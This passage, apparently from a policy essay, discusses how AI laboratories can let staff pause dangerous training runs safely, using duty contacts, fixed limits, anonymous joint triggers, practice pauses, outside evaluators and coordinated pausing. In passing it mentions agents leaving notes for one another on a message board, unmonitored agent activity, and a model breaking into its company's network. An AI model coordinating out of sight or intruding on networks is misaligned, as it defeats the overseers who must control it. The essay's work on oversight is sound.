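Managers may worry that staff will use the pause against colleagues, for example by halting a rival team's run. To guard against sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which someone else would review. But nobody knows how fast a dangerous model could get out of control, so even a brief review might take too long. Requiring senior approval to continue a pause beyond an hour limits what a saboteur can do. A laboratory could also ask for a second person's agreement to further pauses by anyone who had called several in a month. That would be safer than punishing people for bad pauses, because honest staff would fear punishment too.

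The proposal is weakest at the end of the first hour. Extending the pause needs senior approval, but restarting the run needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse does not settle what happens if the hour ends and staff have neither. OpenAI's staff needed weeks to understand the warning signs they saw in May 2026, so this will be common. If it restarts by default, the engineer must again prove that the run is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to, so an unexplained alert should keep the run paused.

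### Limits fixed in advance

An engineer who halts a run because a reading has passed a written limit is following orders, while one who ignores the reading has to explain why. A fixed limit therefore lowers b and raises m. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way, as do stock exchange rules that suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges wrote those limits while everyone was calm.

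Hastings-Woodhouse wants two sets of limits with a wide gap between them. A model that reached the lower set would trigger a report to the project's leaders, and one that reached the higher set would trigger a pause. The gap would give people time to prepare and make it harder to claim later that the danger came as a surprise.

Hardly any AI company has written usable limits. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Most also scored near zero for promising to look for dangers they had not already listed. A limit on hacking ability, for example, would not have caught agents leaving notes for one another on a message board, so fixed limits can supplement a person's right to stop the work but can't replace it.

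Frequent false alarms also produce alarm fatigue. If on-call staff receive 100 alerts a month and only one is real, they will soon expect the next to be harmless. A written rule to pause may not help, since pilots still land from unstable approaches when they feel confident, even though the rules forbid it. Managers could raise the limits that trigger alerts, but they would then miss weaker signals. It may be better to plant test alerts that deserve a pause. Nine a month would raise the share of alerts worth acting on from 1% to about 9%, and managers could see who had stopped paying attention.

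Automating the pause avoids the problem of tired staff, but people may then assume that the system is dealing with the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules move discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger, rather than removing it. A laboratory should therefore name a person who answers for each limit, including any decision to loosen it or switch off the monitor behind it. The same paper proposes giving every AI agent an expiry date, after which it stops by default, without any alarm, unless its named owner renews it.

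### Who decides to resume

OpenAI's restart in July 2026 showed that a stop protects nobody if work resumes too soon. Someone who promised a launch date has a reason to believe the explanation given for an alert. In experiments with executives, a new decision-maker was more willing than the original one to drop a failing product. Norway lets its labour inspectorate decide when halted work can continue.

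Giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for the schedule mainly helps staff who think calling a stop is futile. In the earlier example of an engineer with a conscience, the personal threshold was about 36% when managers overrode nine stops in ten. It falls to about 9% if nine in ten hold, although the engineer still stands to lose just as much by calling one.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board vote on a safety case before training resumes, and that a supermajority be required at planned checkpoints, such as before a model gets access to new systems. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The board might never let the project continue if it applied the standard strictly, and under pressure it would probably accept a weaker case and call it adequate. It would also depend on the training team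 to explain what had gone wrong, a problem OpenAI's directors complained of in 2023.

Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A laboratory could poll its staff the same way before restarting a run. On the Challenger call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, so silence counted as consent. If he had asked each engineer by name, those with doubts would have had to either voice them or lie.

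### Naming whoever overrides a warning

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to write down each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether it could still be reversed, with the outcome added later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The names of challengers would stay with the supervisor, but the record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

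This reverses the usual situation, in which the log records who stopped the run and nobody remembers who insisted on continuing. It lowers b for the engineer and gives the manager a personal threshold too, since a manager who overrides a warning now risks blame if the danger is real.

Naming the person who decides may not be enough. Kilminster signed the recommendation to launch Challenger after McDonald refused to, so everyone knew whose decision it was, but the engineers never got a written answer to their argument about cold O-rings. Under the proposal, reviewers would later check whether the person in charge had answered the warning in writing and had not retaliated against the critic. They would not judge the decision by its outcome. This would protect managers who take a reasonable risk and are unlucky. Without that protection, managers might refuse every risk, like surgeons who keep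 their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients.

Staff could also add objections afterwards to protect themselves, or write so many that managers stopped reading them. A summary that leaves out the challenger's name won't conceal who objected if only one person in the company understands the relevant system. Three of the four people who wrote the paper work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its success.

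### Hiding who called the stop

The duty contact already gives staff some protection, because the log can record the contact's post instead of the person who asked. For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse also borrows an idea from American government agencies, where a surrogate can argue an anonymous dissenter's case. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews such disagreements, and the dissenter can appeal. The panel's members ideally come from outside the dissenter's chain of command.

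A joint trigger goes further by letting each person on call register a concern privately. The run would stop once two people had done so, without naming either of them. This borrows from escrows that hold a complaint until a second person makes one. But requiring two people makes a stop less likely. Suppose five people are on call and each independently has a 30% chance of registering a concern when the danger is real. The run would stop 83% of the time if one concern were enough, but only 47% of the time if two were required. Anonymity would have to raise each person's chance of registering a concern to just over 50% to make up the difference.

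Joint triggers are much better at preventing mistaken stops. If each of the five has a 5% chance of pressing when nothing is wrong, a rule requiring one press would stop the run by mistake 23% of the time, and a rule requiring two would do so about 2% of the time. A laboratory could therefore let one person pause the run for an hour but require a joint trigger to extend the pause, since a longer mistaken pause is more disruptive and colleagues will have had time to look at the evidence.

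Random practice pauses hide the person who calls a real one, just as random investigations hide a person who reports wrongdoing. If staff call two pauses a year and the laboratory adds eight at random, a manager who sees the run stop knows only that there is a 20% chance someone asked for it. At 15 minutes each, the eight practice pauses would cost $500,000 at the earlier rate, plus any work lost in restarting from the last saved copy.

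A real stop can pass for a practice pause only until people start looking for its cause, because a nine-hour investigation would show that it wasn't a drill. Practice pauses therefore protect only people who call brief, mistaken stops. That may be enough, since those are the stops people have most reason to regret. Practice pauses also show whether the off switch works. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

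### Checking careers and publishing figures

OpenAI may check on someone 30–45 days after it closes a misconduct investigation, which is too soon to reveal a missed promotion. A laboratory could compare the pay, ratings and promotions of people who stopped work with those of similar colleagues one and two years after the stop. Researchers have used similar comparisons to measure what whistleblowers lose. Staff would have some reason to believe a promise of protection if the laboratory published the results and corrected any unfair losses.

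Too few people will usually call stops for statistics to show whether doing so hurts their chances of promotion. Suppose ten people call stops in a year and 30% of comparable staff are promoted. Without bias, three of the ten would be promoted on average, but there would still be about a 15% chance that one or none would be. Someone outside the management line would therefore have to read the individual appraisals and consider whether a phrase such as "overreacts under pressure" referred to the stop. That reviewer would need to know who called each stop, so the laboratory would have to keep a confidential list and trust somebody with it.

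Published counts of stops would help outsiders tell whether the system works, and show staff that their colleagues use it. But a count alone can mislead, because frequent stops may mean that supervisors are vigilant or that earlier checks are failing, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. They think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop the work. A target for the number of stops would be worse than a bare count, because staff could meet it with trivial pauses.

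The share of stops that uncover a real danger is also useful, but a high share can be a bad sign. A laboratory that stops at a 1% chance of disaster should expect most of its stops to find nothing. If half of them uncover real danger, staff are probably letting weaker warnings pass. Publishing this figure with an explanation might raise v a little, because people would learn that a stop can be right even when it finds nothing.

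Response times are harder to dispute. OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down its tests on 19 July 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House that cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Officials still run drills for it. A laboratory could time its practice pauses in the same way.

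### A route to outsiders

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each committed their companies to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. Under their recommendations, evaluators would take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board and, once such arrangements mature, to a government body in exceptional cases.

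Evaluators could help an engineer whose managers had dismissed an alert by interviewing staff, reading the logs and checking whether anyone had followed it up. They could also acknowledge that a stop was justified when the engineer's managers preferred not to. An engineer who talks to an evaluator attracts less notice than one who writes to a regulator, because evaluators question staff as part of their job.

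METR has tried the idea at two companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitored its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. The other pilot was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues read METR's account of the Anthropic pilot and found no formal procedure to follow if the company refused to fix a problem.

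Evaluators who report every quarter can't respond to an emergency in the middle of the night, and those who depend on a company's goodwill may soften their reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators can't stop anything. They want a team with funding that no single laboratory controls and a contractual right to halt a short list of actions, such as letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. An emergency stop would be brief unless an independent body extended it, and the laboratory could appeal quickly. But a team with this right may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

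Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced inspections, and warn that a laboratory might have to pause a large training run for one. That would help staff who fear blame for calling a pause, because an inspection would give them another innocent explanation for it.

### One alert from start to finish

At 3:00 a.m. a monitor flags odd traffic from a training run. Under the ordinary arrangements described at the start, the engineer on call has 15 minutes to either halt the run alone or email a manager who is asleep. The engineer thinks a logging tool is probably causing the traffic, sends the email and lets the run continue.

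With these designs in place, the engineer calls the duty contact, who halts the run by 3:05 without asking for proof. The log attributes the pause to the duty contact. The engineer then writes a few lines about what the monitor showed and what would prove the alarm false. A security specialist and someone from the risk team try to trace the traffic. The head of the run joins the call and argues that the traffic comes from the logging tool. This may well be right, but the head of the run has no power to restart it.

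At 4:00 nobody can explain the traffic. The duty contact wakes an executive from outside the training team, who extends the pause and signs the extension. Two of the five people on call have also privately registered concern, so the executive knows the engineer is not the only one worried. At noon the investigators find that a badly configured logging tool caused the traffic. People who aren't responsible for the schedule check the explanation, ask each person involved whether they object, and restart the run. At the rate given earlier, the nine-hour pause has cost $2.25 million.

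| Person | At risk without the designs | At risk with the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | A reputation for false alarms after a stop, or blame if the danger was real | An hour of explaining, and some gossip if colleagues guess who called |
| Duty contact | No such post | Blame for refusing or delaying a request |
| Head of the run | A missed date, with a quiet word to the engineer as the easiest remedy | A missed date, and a named record of any attempt to override the pause |
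| Executive who extends the pause | Little, having slept through it | Criticism for $2.25 million spent on a logging tool |
| Chief executive | Learning of a disaster from another company | Explaining a delay with no danger to show for it |

The designs move much of the fallout from the engineer to senior people, who are paid to bear it and can defend themselves better. The executive at 4:00 is now the person most tempted to give way, so the later checks on pay and promotion should cover executives too.

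Suppose the designs cut b from 2 units to 0.1 and raise v from 0.2 to 0.5, and managers uphold nine stops in ten. An engineer whose conscience is worth 20 units would stop at a risk of about 0.5%, compared with 36% when managers override nine stops in ten. An hour's pause becomes worthwhile at 0.025%, so this engineer would still not stop too often. All these inputs are guesses, and a laboratory would learn more from a year of practice pauses than from this calculation.

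None of this helps if the engineer glances at the traffic, feels sure the logging tool is causing it and goes back to sleep. To cover that case, the laboratory needs the fixed limit, which pages a second person regardless of what the engineer thinks.

### Rivals who carry on

A company might accept all of these designs for short pauses and still refuse a long one, because its competitors would keep working. Anthropic firmly commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It must have either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the catastrophic risks. In a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to skip a pause is greatest, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

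In the model, if a long pause would also lose the company $90 million of business to rivals, the cost of the pause, C, rises from $10 million to $100 million and the organisation's threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If there is also an even chance that a rival would cause the same accident anyway, the pause averts only half the expected harm and the threshold doubles to 20%. The company would then not want an engineer to stop a run with a 15% chance of an accident, even if she were perfectly protected from blame.

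Coordinated pausing is meant to change that calculation. A laboratory that found a dangerous ability in its model would alert the others, and all of them would pause similar work until they had agreed on safeguards. Whether they would keep to this depends on how much a laboratory gains by continuing while the others pause. Suppose each of two laboratories gets 3 units of benefit if both pause, 1 if both continue, and nothing if it pauses alone. If continuing alone brings 2, each should pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. A conditional pledge, which binds neither until both have signed, can give them that confidence. If continuing alone brings 4, each gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, and a pledge is useless without inspections and penalties.

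Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pledge of this kind, in which stops on training and release would bind laboratories only once a set number had signed, as with many treaties. They admit that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the pledge or move the work abroad. Embedded evaluators could check whether signatories had paused, a use that Charnock and colleagues suggest for the future. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also need assurance from governments that they are not breaking competition law.

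Researchers could also each pledge to stop a certain kind of work if, say, half of their counterparts at the leading laboratories pledged the same. A trusted outsider would keep the names secret until enough had signed. Nobody would have to step forward alone, and no company could easily replace them all at once. The staff statement of July 2026 shows that well over a thousand people will sign something together, but signing it did not require anyone to stop working. Such a pledge might also lose force over time, because laboratories increasingly use AI to build AI and may come to depend less on the signatories.

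Amodei, whose company delayed its own training in November, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A national law would solve the problem among companies in one country, but not between countries.

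No internal design can stop a rival's model or make up for the business a company loses by waiting, but those limits apply to pauses of weeks or months. If a company's model is breaking into the company's own network, it makes no difference to that danger whether competitors also pause, and stopping for an hour will hardly affect a race that lasts for years.
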